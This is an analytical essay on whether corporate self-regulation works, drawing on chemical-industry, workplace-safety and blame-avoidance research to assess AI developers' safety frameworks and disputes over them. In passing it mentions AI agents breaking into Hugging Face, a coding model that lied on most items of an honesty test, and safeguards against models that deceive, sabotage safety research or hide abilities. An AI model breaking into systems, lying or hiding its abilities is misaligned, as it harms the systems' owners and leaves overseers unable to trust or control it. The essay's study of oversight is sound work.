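King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members polluted less as a result. They combined federal records of toxic releases with employment data for 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

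Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than comparable companies, and their relative performance then improved more slowly than nonmembers' did. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, this difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They therefore advise caution about claiming that the program did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

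Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over those ten years, so a member could report impressive progress even if the code had contributed nothing.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, made a more serious attempt to account for companies choosing whether to join. They used data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join the program, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member. As long as Dow doesn't transfer cleaner technology between the plants, the New Jersey pressure shouldn't affect pollution in Louisiana in any other way, so a change there can more safely be attributed to membership.

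By one estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so this equaled losing nearly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the draft, which used a smaller sample, membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average, and only some versions of the analysis showed an average increase, of 7 to 9 percent.

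King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership can hide a company's poor performance. Companies with the same badge are harder to tell apart, so campaigners and regulators may put less pressure on the worst polluters. After an accident, a company could also cite its membership as evidence that it had not been careless.

But the program seems to have worked better for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a drop of 69 percent. When the study instead matched members with similar nonmembers, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants.

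The two sets of results are compatible if companies follow a code more readily when they benefit from it. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and kill its staff, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbors. This explanation is an inference that neither study tested. If it is right, AI developers may need little outside pressure to protect their models from thieves, because a theft would hurt them badly. They would need more pressure to spend money on preventing harm to strangers, such as the misuse of a model to make a pathogen.

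### What changed when certification became compulsory

The trade association agreed that the program needed reform. When Lenox presented further research in 2002, the association replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

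Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the new system in a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. From 2005, accredited auditors had to inspect each member's headquarters and facilities. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The auditors checked that the company had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing whether it met them, but did not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

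In the finished study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

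Certification may still have helped, because a modest benefit could be hard to detect in these results. Vidovic and colleagues' draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the industry modeled its certification. Both found that certified facilities cut pollution more than others did. King also came to think that the reforms had helped. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he reports that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

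The association now also publishes results. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members had cut their sulfur oxide emissions by 45 percent since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 percent. These figures are more useful than a count of certificates, but without a comparison group they can't show what the program achieved.

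An AI developer should be careful about what an outside reviewer certifies, because an audit may certify a weak procedure without improving it. Anthropic's annual review of procedural compliance has the same limit as the chemical industry's audits.

### Why harsher threats may not help

Some evidence suggests that self-regulation needs stronger penalties behind it. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, whose industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had the backing of a federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In a detailed study, Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, though he studied a single, unusual industry with few companies and little competition.

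In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of them later complied better with the law.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely to when they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were also less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked worst for those that most needed to improve.

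Short and Toffel argue that a direct threat can weaken a company's own desire to do the right thing. Managers who volunteer may feel bound by their decision, while those who sign under pressure may do the minimum until the pressure eases. Kalev and Dobbin found something similar inside companies, where managers resisted training that seemed to come from the law. Selection could also explain part of the result, because a company that promises nothing until threatened was probably less willing to begin with.

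The finding suggests that steady surveillance of a whole industry does more than an ultimatum to one company. Penalties still have a role. Regular inspections matter partly because a regulator can punish what it finds, and in Gujarat the plants that cleaned up most were those with the most to fear from an honest report. For AI developers, a legal penalty that applies to everyone, or bad publicity after a breach, may have a different effect from a demand that one company sign something by a deadline. On this evidence, outsiders should follow up especially carefully on promises made in a crisis, including those OpenAI made after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

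### How American prosecutors judge a program

The US Justice Department has published guidance for prosecutors who must decide how much credit a company deserves for its compliance program. The September 2024 edition of *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* is built around three questions:

1. Is the program well designed?
2. Does the company apply it in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to work?
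3. Does it work in practice?

The second question is the most useful for an AI developer. To answer it, prosecutors compare the money and technology a company gives its compliance staff with what it devotes to pursuing business. They also ask whether those staff are senior enough and can reach the board directly, and whether the company rewards compliance and penalizes misconduct, for example by withholding or recovering pay.

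To answer the third question, prosecutors look at how the company tests its program, investigates problems and corrects their causes. A violation doesn't automatically mean the program failed, since no program can prevent every violation.

The guidance can't guarantee good judgment. Prosecutors usually apply it after something has gone wrong, when they can demand documents, which an outside assessor of an AI developer can't do. Companies can also reduce its questions to paperwork. The department warned that its 2017 edition wasn't a checklist, but Soltes saw companies treat it as a manual and pick out data that made their programs look effective.

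In one question from that edition, which Chen and Soltes reprint, prosecutors asked whether the company had "stopped, modified, or more closely examined" specific deals because of compliance concerns. This question is hard to answer with paperwork alone. An AI developer would answer the equivalent question with a list of releases and training runs that changed because of a safety review. For each one, it would need to show what it had planned, what the reviewers found, and what it did afterwards.

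### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and they compete for it with the teams that train new models and serve customers. OpenAI made an unusually specific promise in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It announced a team called Superalignment to work on the problem, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

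OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power over four years but did not say how it would spread this out, so the team could have received little at first without the company breaking its word. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had "to date" in July 2023, so the team's portion would become a smaller share of what the company was using as it bought more chips.

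Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company broke up their team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20 percent.

OpenAI said it was moving the team's members into its other research groups to make safety work part of those groups. Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted that the company had much more to do. That summer he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

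Altman's version has some merit. A separate safety team can become isolated, and people who build safeguards into products also do safety work. A share of all computing resources would also be larger than the same share of what the company had in 2023. But the original promise was for research on controlling superhuman AI, and under the new version OpenAI could also count ordinary work, such as running filters on its products. Altman's post didn't say how much OpenAI had already spent. The original promise covers four years, ending in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it hasn't broken it.

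It is therefore hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short. The evidence that the team lacked computing power is fairly strong, since one of its leaders said so publicly and others told a reporter the same. But the records that would show the size of the shortfall aren't public. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by defining which work counted and having someone outside the research teams publish the total each year.

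The percentage of computing power given to safety research would still be an imperfect measure, because a company can waste that power or provide it when nobody else wants it. A record of what the safety team asked for, how much it got, and how long it waited compared with the product teams would be more informative. A safety team that needs 5 percent and always gets it on time is better off than one that gets 20 percent after the launch.

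### Staff, time and pay

The same approach works for people and time. The advertised size of a developer's safety department may include many people who do long-term research and have no part in release decisions. An assessor should ask how many people can run and check the tests for the next release, and whether anyone could replace them if they fell ill or resigned. If the same six people have to test three models in one month, they may be unable to follow a framework written with one release in mind.

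Evaluations can be rushed even when a company means well. Anthropic dealt with this by allowing more time between them. A company can also keep the interval and hire more testers, which costs money but doesn't weaken the rule. An assessor can learn something from which option a company chooses, and from whether it moves the launch date when testing starts late. If it always shortens testing to keep the launch date, the product team is setting the deadline.

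The power to stop a release also depends on resources. Even an officer whose approval is required, like Anthropic's, needs evidence to justify withholding it. If the officer has to borrow staff and computing power from the team that wants to launch to investigate a suspected problem, that team can make the veto hard to use without challenging it. Controlling a small reserve of computing power might help the officer more than a higher title would.

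Consequences for individuals are harder to find in the published procedures. The main kinds of procedure developers have added cover who reviews, who approves and who receives the report, with much less on what happens to an executive who launches without a required review. Many AI company employees also own shares, so a successful launch can make them richer and a delay may cost them money.

A company could hold back part of senior managers' bonuses until a reviewer confirmed that they had followed the framework. But if managers lost money for every breach that staff reported, they would have a reason to discourage reports. It would be safer to penalize people for hiding a breach or bypassing a review than for finding a problem. In the diversity research, judging managers partly on diversity did harm where nobody was responsible for the goal, so a bonus scheme is a poor substitute for an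 officer with real authority.

Promotions may matter more than bonuses, because colleagues notice them. An assessor could ask what happened to the last manager who delayed a product for safety reasons, and to the last one who ignored a reviewer and met the deadline. If the second manager now runs a larger team, staff will conclude that the company enforces deadlines rather than safety reviews.

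## What can outsiders see, and what have they found?

A company's staff can see who gets promoted after a skipped review, but customers, journalists and regulators usually can't, which makes it hard for them to pressure a company that ignores its procedures.

Suppose Northfield, the invented developer, had been required to publish its reviewers' recommendations alongside each release date. Anyone could have seen that it released a model on 1 June when its reviewers wanted three more weeks of testing. If customers or job applicants cared, this would have hurt the company, and its managers might have moved the date to avoid that. Outsiders could also have compared Northfield with its competitors. If three of them had found time for the extra tests, a claim by Northfield that it had no time would have been less convincing.

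This works only if somebody looks, somebody cares, and the company can't choose what to show.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence that publicity changes behavior comes from American workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year. In 2009 OSHA's headquarters set a common rule that its regional offices would issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, and send it to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA didn't announce the threshold, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it.

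Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to measure the effect of the publicity. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first. Comparing what happened afterwards near the two kinds of workplace is therefore close to an experiment in which OSHA chose at random which workplaces to publicize.

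A press release about an employer's penalty led to 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. Serious injuries fell too. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, the effect weakened with distance but extended up to 50 kilometers. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) compares this with earlier research in which a typical inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent, so employers seem to have improved more after reading about a neighbor's penalty than after being inspected themselves.

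Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. That figure depends heavily on assumptions, since an earlier draft (2017) conservatively estimated at least 40. The evidence that press releases worked is much stronger than the evidence for either number.

They didn't work everywhere, though. Workplaces showed improvement only where labor unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that workers can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions only if they have some bargaining power. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) reported that the effect was also larger in areas with robust local newspapers. Customers can also put pressure on companies. Starbucks dropped a flavorings supplier a week after OSHA publicized the supplier's violations.

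AI developers face some of the same pressures. Experienced researchers are hard to replace, so a company might change course to keep them, although many of them also own shares and would lose money from a delay. The main difference is that the public learns less about AI developers. OSHA's press releases described what its inspectors had found inside the building and how much the employer had to pay. People who track AI developers mostly rely on what the companies publish, and readers have no official penalty to help them judge how serious a problem is.

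### Publishing the harmless part

A company that chooses what to reveal about itself can give a false overall picture even if every figure is accurate. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied environmental reporting by 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They define selective disclosure as revealing relatively harmless impacts while leaving out more damaging ones.

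An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel illustrates the measure with a railroad that produces 27 pollutants. The railroad publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81 percent, which looks very open. But those 22 account for only 51 percent of its environmental damage. Its selective disclosure score is the difference, 0.81 minus 0.51, or 0.30.

Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective about what they disclosed, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny and international pressure to be open. The researchers' explanation is that heavy polluters expect activists and journalists to check their claims. The study can't prove this, and it used damage estimates based largely on each company's revenue in each industry. But it suggests that scrutiny can make disclosure more honest as well as more common.

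An AI developer could similarly publish 40 test results for a new model and leave out the two that worried its reviewers. Outsiders couldn't calculate a score like the railroad's, because there is no agreed list of what a developer should test and no estimate of how much of the danger each test covers. A long safety report is therefore weak evidence of openness, but an assessor can compare it with the developer's previous report and ask about any missing tests.

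### What trackers of AI developers have found

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to assess this from public documents.

They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest with their coauthors. A company got a point only if its own documents, not leaks or news reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

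The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The table compares four companies' scores on each commitment with the average for all 16 companies.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
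| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Adversarial testing | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% or 23% |

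The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it. Wang and colleagues give two averages because they score one company, Palantir, inconsistently, but this commitment ranks last by either one. By the lower count, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Some of those companies may have good security that they don't describe, since a description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that for every indicator, at least one company had published something. The high average for watermarking, by contrast, overstates what companies do, because many got full marks without making any audio or images to watermark.

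One indicator gave a company a point if its documents showed that its trust and safety team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got the point, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall, did not. Companies seem more willing to publish their test results than to disclose how much power their safety staff have.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index used more recent evidence, but its June 3 cutoff was still too early to include the Hugging Face breach. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. The grades don't measure how closely a company follows its own framework, because the index also covers subjects such as privacy and military use, and the experts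 could weight the indicators as they liked.

xAI fell from a D to an F in the same edition for which, for the first time, it failed to return the institute's survey. Its practices may have got worse, or the experts may simply have known less about them. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

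Few projects focus on whether companies follow their safety frameworks. SaferAI rates the text of the frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. AI Lab Watch looks more broadly at what companies do to prevent catastrophes, but its creator last updated it in September 2025. Watchtower, a site run by the watchdog group the Midas Project, comes closest to tracking adherence. It records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The group is openly critical of the companies, so its accusations need to be read alongside the companies' replies.

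### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity but was treating it as High. OpenAI had never done this for a launch before.

The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's own framework, this decision triggered a requirement for a second set of safeguards, against misalignment, which is when a model works against its developer's intentions. These are meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release and had therefore broken California's AI safety law, according to Fortune (2026).

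OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the Midas Project's side. She reports that OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

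OpenAI's reading may be what the framework's writers intended. But the company clarified the rule in the same report in which it relied on the clarification. Under its reading, whether the safeguards apply also depends on an ability that the company can't reliably measure. A more cautious company would have applied the safeguards until it could measure that ability, just as OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence.

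No independent body had the job of settling the argument before the release. The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for models it used internally on a large scale.

Outsiders could raise the February dispute only because OpenAI had published its framework and its classification of the model. If OpenAI had quietly classified the model below High, which the evidence might have allowed, the Midas Project would have had much less to object to.

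### Google and Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and this update seemed to qualify. Google had published a framework report on Gemini 3 Pro (2025) the previous November, so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for the update.

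Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further safety evaluations, and that these showed the update was safe to release.

The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a model card (2026) for it. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on this model all along, and that for seven days people were using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The trade press article *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) offers some support for this. It describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that could mean only that the two shared techniques.

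The words Gallagher quotes from Google's promise call for evaluations but don't mention publishing them. Google may therefore have kept the promise if it ran the extra evaluations before the launch, and probably broke it if it didn't. The public record would look the same in both cases. This is a general problem for outsiders, since a missing document may mean that nobody did the work or that nobody published it. Google could have removed much of the doubt by listing the date and subject of each evaluation, even if it kept the results secret.

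Even when a developer publishes a test result, outsiders may dispute its account of whether a safety threshold applies. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

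OpenAI, Google and xAI all defended themselves by arguing that a rule didn't apply or that earlier work already satisfied it. Making breaches visible may encourage this, because a company that can't hide a breach has a strong reason to decide there wasn't one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But outsiders should examine how a company decides whether a rule applies as closely as they examine whether it then follows the rule.

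### Breaches that companies report themselves

Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed its 2024 shortfalls itself. An outsider would have needed the dates of two rounds of internal testing to notice that one had finished three days late, and the weaknesses in some of the tests would have been even harder to discover. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, which is plausible for the delay but harder to assess for the weak tests without seeing them.

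Such honesty can make a company look worse than its competitors. Suppose two developers each miss six testing deadlines in a year. The first reports all six, while the second reports none and a journalist discovers one. Anyone who counts the known breaches will think the second is six times as reliable. Executives at the first may then decide to report less the following year.

Scores like those of Wang and colleagues have the opposite bias. A company earns points for describing its work and none for work it keeps private, so a company that discloses a lot can outscore a careful one. Neither a list of violations nor a transparency score can replace a record of what a company did.

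A company that reported most of its known breaches before anyone else noticed them probably has a working system for catching its own mistakes. But if nobody outside is looking, a company could admit to one trivial lapse, hide ten serious ones, and appear to have reported everything. A useful admission includes details that a company would prefer to leave out, such as how long the problem lasted, which models it affected and whether any release went ahead in the meantime.

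Regulators and customers also influence what companies admit. If they treat a breach that a company reports voluntarily as harshly as one that someone else exposes, companies will soon report fewer breaches.

### What employees can reveal

Employees can often tell whether a company skipped a procedure or followed it without publishing that it had, since someone on the testing team knows whether a test took place. The public learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power from one of the team's former leaders and from people who spoke to a reporter, not from the company.

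In the United States, an employee who complains about a workplace hazard can trigger an OSHA inspection. The internal channels in AI developers' policies send the complaint to the company instead. That can work well if the complaint reaches someone with the power to act and no stake in the launch. Anthropic lets staff go to an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which helps if the complaint is about the officer. But outsiders learn nothing unless the company publishes the result or the employee takes the complaint outside the company.

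The Future of Life Institute assesses whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether employees can safely use it. A company can do well on one of these and poorly on another. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the institute found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that bars someone from criticizing the company) and by suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute found no clear channel for whistleblowers at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

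Even a good policy on complaints may not reassure the people who most need it. If only four people ran a test, their colleagues can probably guess who made an anonymous complaint about it. A company with no complaints may have no problems, or its staff may think complaining is unwise. Companies could help outsiders tell which by publishing how many reports they received, how many they upheld and what they changed.

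Employees can be wrong, too. A researcher may see one skipped test without knowing that another team ran it. Journalists often can't check a claim that a test was skipped, because the proof is in the company's files. An outside reviewer with access to those files can check it, if employees are free to talk to the reviewer in private.

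## Does the paperwork manage the danger or the blame?

People who write safety reports know that others may use the reports to assign blame after an accident, so they have a reason to protect themselves and their employer as well as to warn about the danger. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) argued that self-protection was crowding out the warning in many professions.

Power, an accounting professor, started with auditors, who check a company's accounts on behalf of people who rely on them. The primary risk is that the accounts are seriously wrong. But an auditor who approves bad accounts may lose money and reputation, which Power calls a secondary risk. Audit firms used to think mainly about errors in their clients' accounts, but by the 1990s they were also thinking hard about the risk to themselves, for example when deciding which clients to accept. Power saw the same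 shift in government, insurance and other institutions that are supposed to handle danger for other people.

### How guarded opinions replace useful ones

Organizations begin to manage blame when people expect it for any bad outcome, including one that followed from a reasonable decision. They add internal rules, and each rule requires a record that somebody followed it. Staff then worry about being caught without the right record, which takes time and attention away from the danger. When asked for their judgment, they give an opinion that nobody can hold against them later, so the person who asked learns less.

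Power's simplest example is the student reference. Universities' references had become so bland that employers stopped relying on them and hired consultants to check applicants instead. Defensive reporting can also produce too much information. When Britain required accountants and lawyers to report suspected money laundering, the press expected them to send the authorities large numbers of reports just to protect themselves. The authorities could easily miss the few reports that matter.

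In Power's account, professionals can rely on disclaimers without being lazy or cowardly. One who drops them takes on extra risk while colleagues stay protected, so Power thought that no person or firm could sensibly change course alone. He also doubted that reforming liability law would help much, because defensive habits had become part of how organizations worked. He wanted workplaces that didn't look for someone to blame, and a public that accepted that an honest, reasonable judgment can turn out wrong.

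The risk to a company's reputation can differ from the danger it poses to others, as Power's account of Shell shows. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, at sea. Calculations suggested that this would do the least environmental harm, but campaigners organized a boycott and Shell lost business. The case counts against the objection that the two risks are the same because a company with a valuable reputation protects it best by avoiding harm. Power does accept that it is rational for such companies to manage their reputations. For an AI developer, the two risks would probably differ most when nobody could trace a harm to its model.

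Power based much of this on observation. He called his survey of 20 years of accountancy magazines "impressionistic", so his argument is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding.

### How scrutiny creates new risks for institutions

*A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) describes a similar process among regulators. It distinguishes societal risks, which threaten the public and their environment, from institutional risks, such as legal liability and a damaged reputation, which threaten the organizations that manage societal risks.

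Rothstein explained the connection in a magazine article (LSE, 2006). Tighter scrutiny forces officials to record failures that might once have gone unnoticed, and every recorded failure can damage the institution. Officials like to describe their work in terms of risk because doing so lets them acknowledge in advance that something may go wrong. As outsiders increasingly held agencies to account for failures, the agencies came to treat probation, mental health and child welfare as risk management problems. Institutions can also misjudge the threat to themselves, as when some local councils took down hanging flower baskets although there had been no accidents.

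A safety framework may have this effect on an AI developer. Once a company publishes a threshold, crossing it is a problem for the company as well as a sign of danger. The pressure Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic fits this pattern.

Boerbaitz's review of *The Blame Game*, by the political scientist Christopher Hood, describes three ways officials avoid blame. They can change how events look, for example by keeping a low profile. They can divide up responsibility so that blame falls elsewhere. Or they can change what they do, often by following strict protocols. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish blame avoidance that anticipates trouble from blame avoidance that reacts to it. A safety report that a developer publishes with a new model could only be the anticipatory kind.

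### What researchers found when they looked

*Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined how British institutions managed six risks. In three cases, they faced growing demands for openness: the release of sex offenders who had abused children, pesticide residues in food and water, and benzene from car exhausts. Hood and Rothstein compared three predictions: organizations might comply, reshape each demand to suit themselves, or resist at first and give way in stages.

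The desire to limit blame and liability best explained what the organizations did, although no prediction fitted all the evidence. Simple compliance accounted for only a minority of their behavior. Hood and Rothstein list six ways to limit blame and liability: delaying, denying the problem, reorganizing responsibilities, withdrawing a service, turning decisions into formal procedures, and preparing excuses before criticism arrives.

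The sex offender case shows several of these together. A 1997 law required the police to record offenders' names and addresses, which made officials easier to blame if someone on the list offended again. The police and other agencies introduced checklists for assessing offenders. Many of the officials interviewed said that a completed checklist would help defend them if the assessment proved wrong. Agencies also began making decisions jointly so that none would carry the blame alone. Local officials protected themselves by classing many offenders as high risk, which put more strain on housing services.

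Staff who fear blame may exaggerate a danger as well as play it down. A nervous safety team at an AI developer could call every model high-risk, and managers would soon be unable to tell from its warnings which launch to worry about.

The study covers only three cases under pressure, and it can't show whether defensive behavior left the public less safe. Hood and Rothstein acknowledge that a new checklist could reflect a real change in an organization's values or just be a shield against critics. In a later, more statistical test, *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues estimated how officeholders' responses to two British school exam failures affected the next day's level of blame. The results were broadly consistent with theories of blame avoidance but didn't precisely fit the staged retreat the researchers had predicted.

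Surveys of managers provide more direct evidence that self-protection changes decisions. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration and defined a decision as defensive if the manager thought one option was best for the organization but chose another for self-protection. A common example is hiring consultants to endorse a decision the manager has already made.

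On average, managers said 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. Eighty percent admitted to at least one, and 17 percent said at least half had been. The researchers found that a major cause was teams' habit of looking for someone to blame after a failure. But the figures are self-reported, fewer than one in 20 of the organization's managers took part, and senior managers could decline to pass on the invitation. The researchers think the true figures are probably higher.

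*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) adds some causal evidence from a scenario experiment with 315 managers. The managers made more defensive choices when low psychological safety, roughly a fear of admitting mistakes, was combined with a leader who lacked authenticity. An authentic leader could make up for the lack of psychological safety. But the situations were invented, and the managers might behave differently with their own jobs at stake.

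Taken together, this is fairly good evidence that fear of blame changes decisions. The evidence that it makes safety documents less useful is weaker. There is little direct evidence from inside AI developers, so applying any of this to them is an inference.

### Two reports of one test

Suppose that Northfield, the invented developer, tests whether its new model helps untrained people to plan dangerous laboratory work. With the old model, 6 of 40 volunteers produced a plan that experts judged workable. With the new one, 14 of another 40 did. Northfield's framework calls for stronger safeguards at 16. A reviewer who wanted to help the launch committee might write:

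> Fourteen of 40 volunteers succeeded, two short of our threshold of 16. Six succeeded with the previous model. With so few volunteers, luck could easily explain the shortfall, and we had only two days to get the best performance out of the model. We think there is about a one in three chance that the model would reach the threshold in a fuller test. We recommend delaying the launch by three weeks to run that test with 120 volunteers. If fewer than a third succeed, we would support release.

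A reviewer who was worried about a future investigation might write:

> We evaluated the model under our framework. It did somewhat better than the previous model on certain tasks but remained below the relevant threshold. No evaluation can fully capture real-world use, and further testing may be appropriate. A cross-functional group reviewed the findings.

Every sentence in the defensive report is true. Northfield can point to its warning about real-world use if the model later helps someone make a weapon, and to the threshold if nothing happens. But the launch committee can't tell from the report how close the result was to the threshold, how far to trust the result, or what the reviewers want done.

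The useful report exposes its writer to more blame. If Northfield ignored the advice and people died, a lawyer would quote the "one in three". If the fuller test found nothing, the sales team might remember who had delayed them by three weeks. These are good reasons for a reviewer to prefer the defensive report, even in a company where everyone means well.

The useful report also lets others check the reviewer's judgment. A single estimate of a one-in-three chance of reaching the threshold proves little, but if a team made 30 such estimates and the threshold was reached 25 times, the team was clearly too optimistic. Nobody could check the team's judgment this way from 30 statements that further testing may be appropriate.

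### Signs in real documents

Outsiders can't tell from a published document alone why a company worded it as it did. The passages below have features that Power and Hood would lead us to look for, but each also has an innocent explanation.

Disclaimers are the easiest to find. One limits Anthropic's annual outside review to procedural compliance. Power noticed that auditors also tended to judge management's processes, and that concern about liability made them hesitant to say publicly whether controls worked. But there is a good reason to keep the review narrow, since an outsider without much AI expertise can reliably check whether staff followed a rule. The disclaimer would be more worrying if nobody else judged the outcomes. METR does some of this when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, which supports the view that the outside review is narrow for practical reasons rather than to avoid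 blame. Comparing several test reports helps separate disclaimers that name a weakness in a particular test, which are useful, from those repeated unchanged in every report, which probably aren't.

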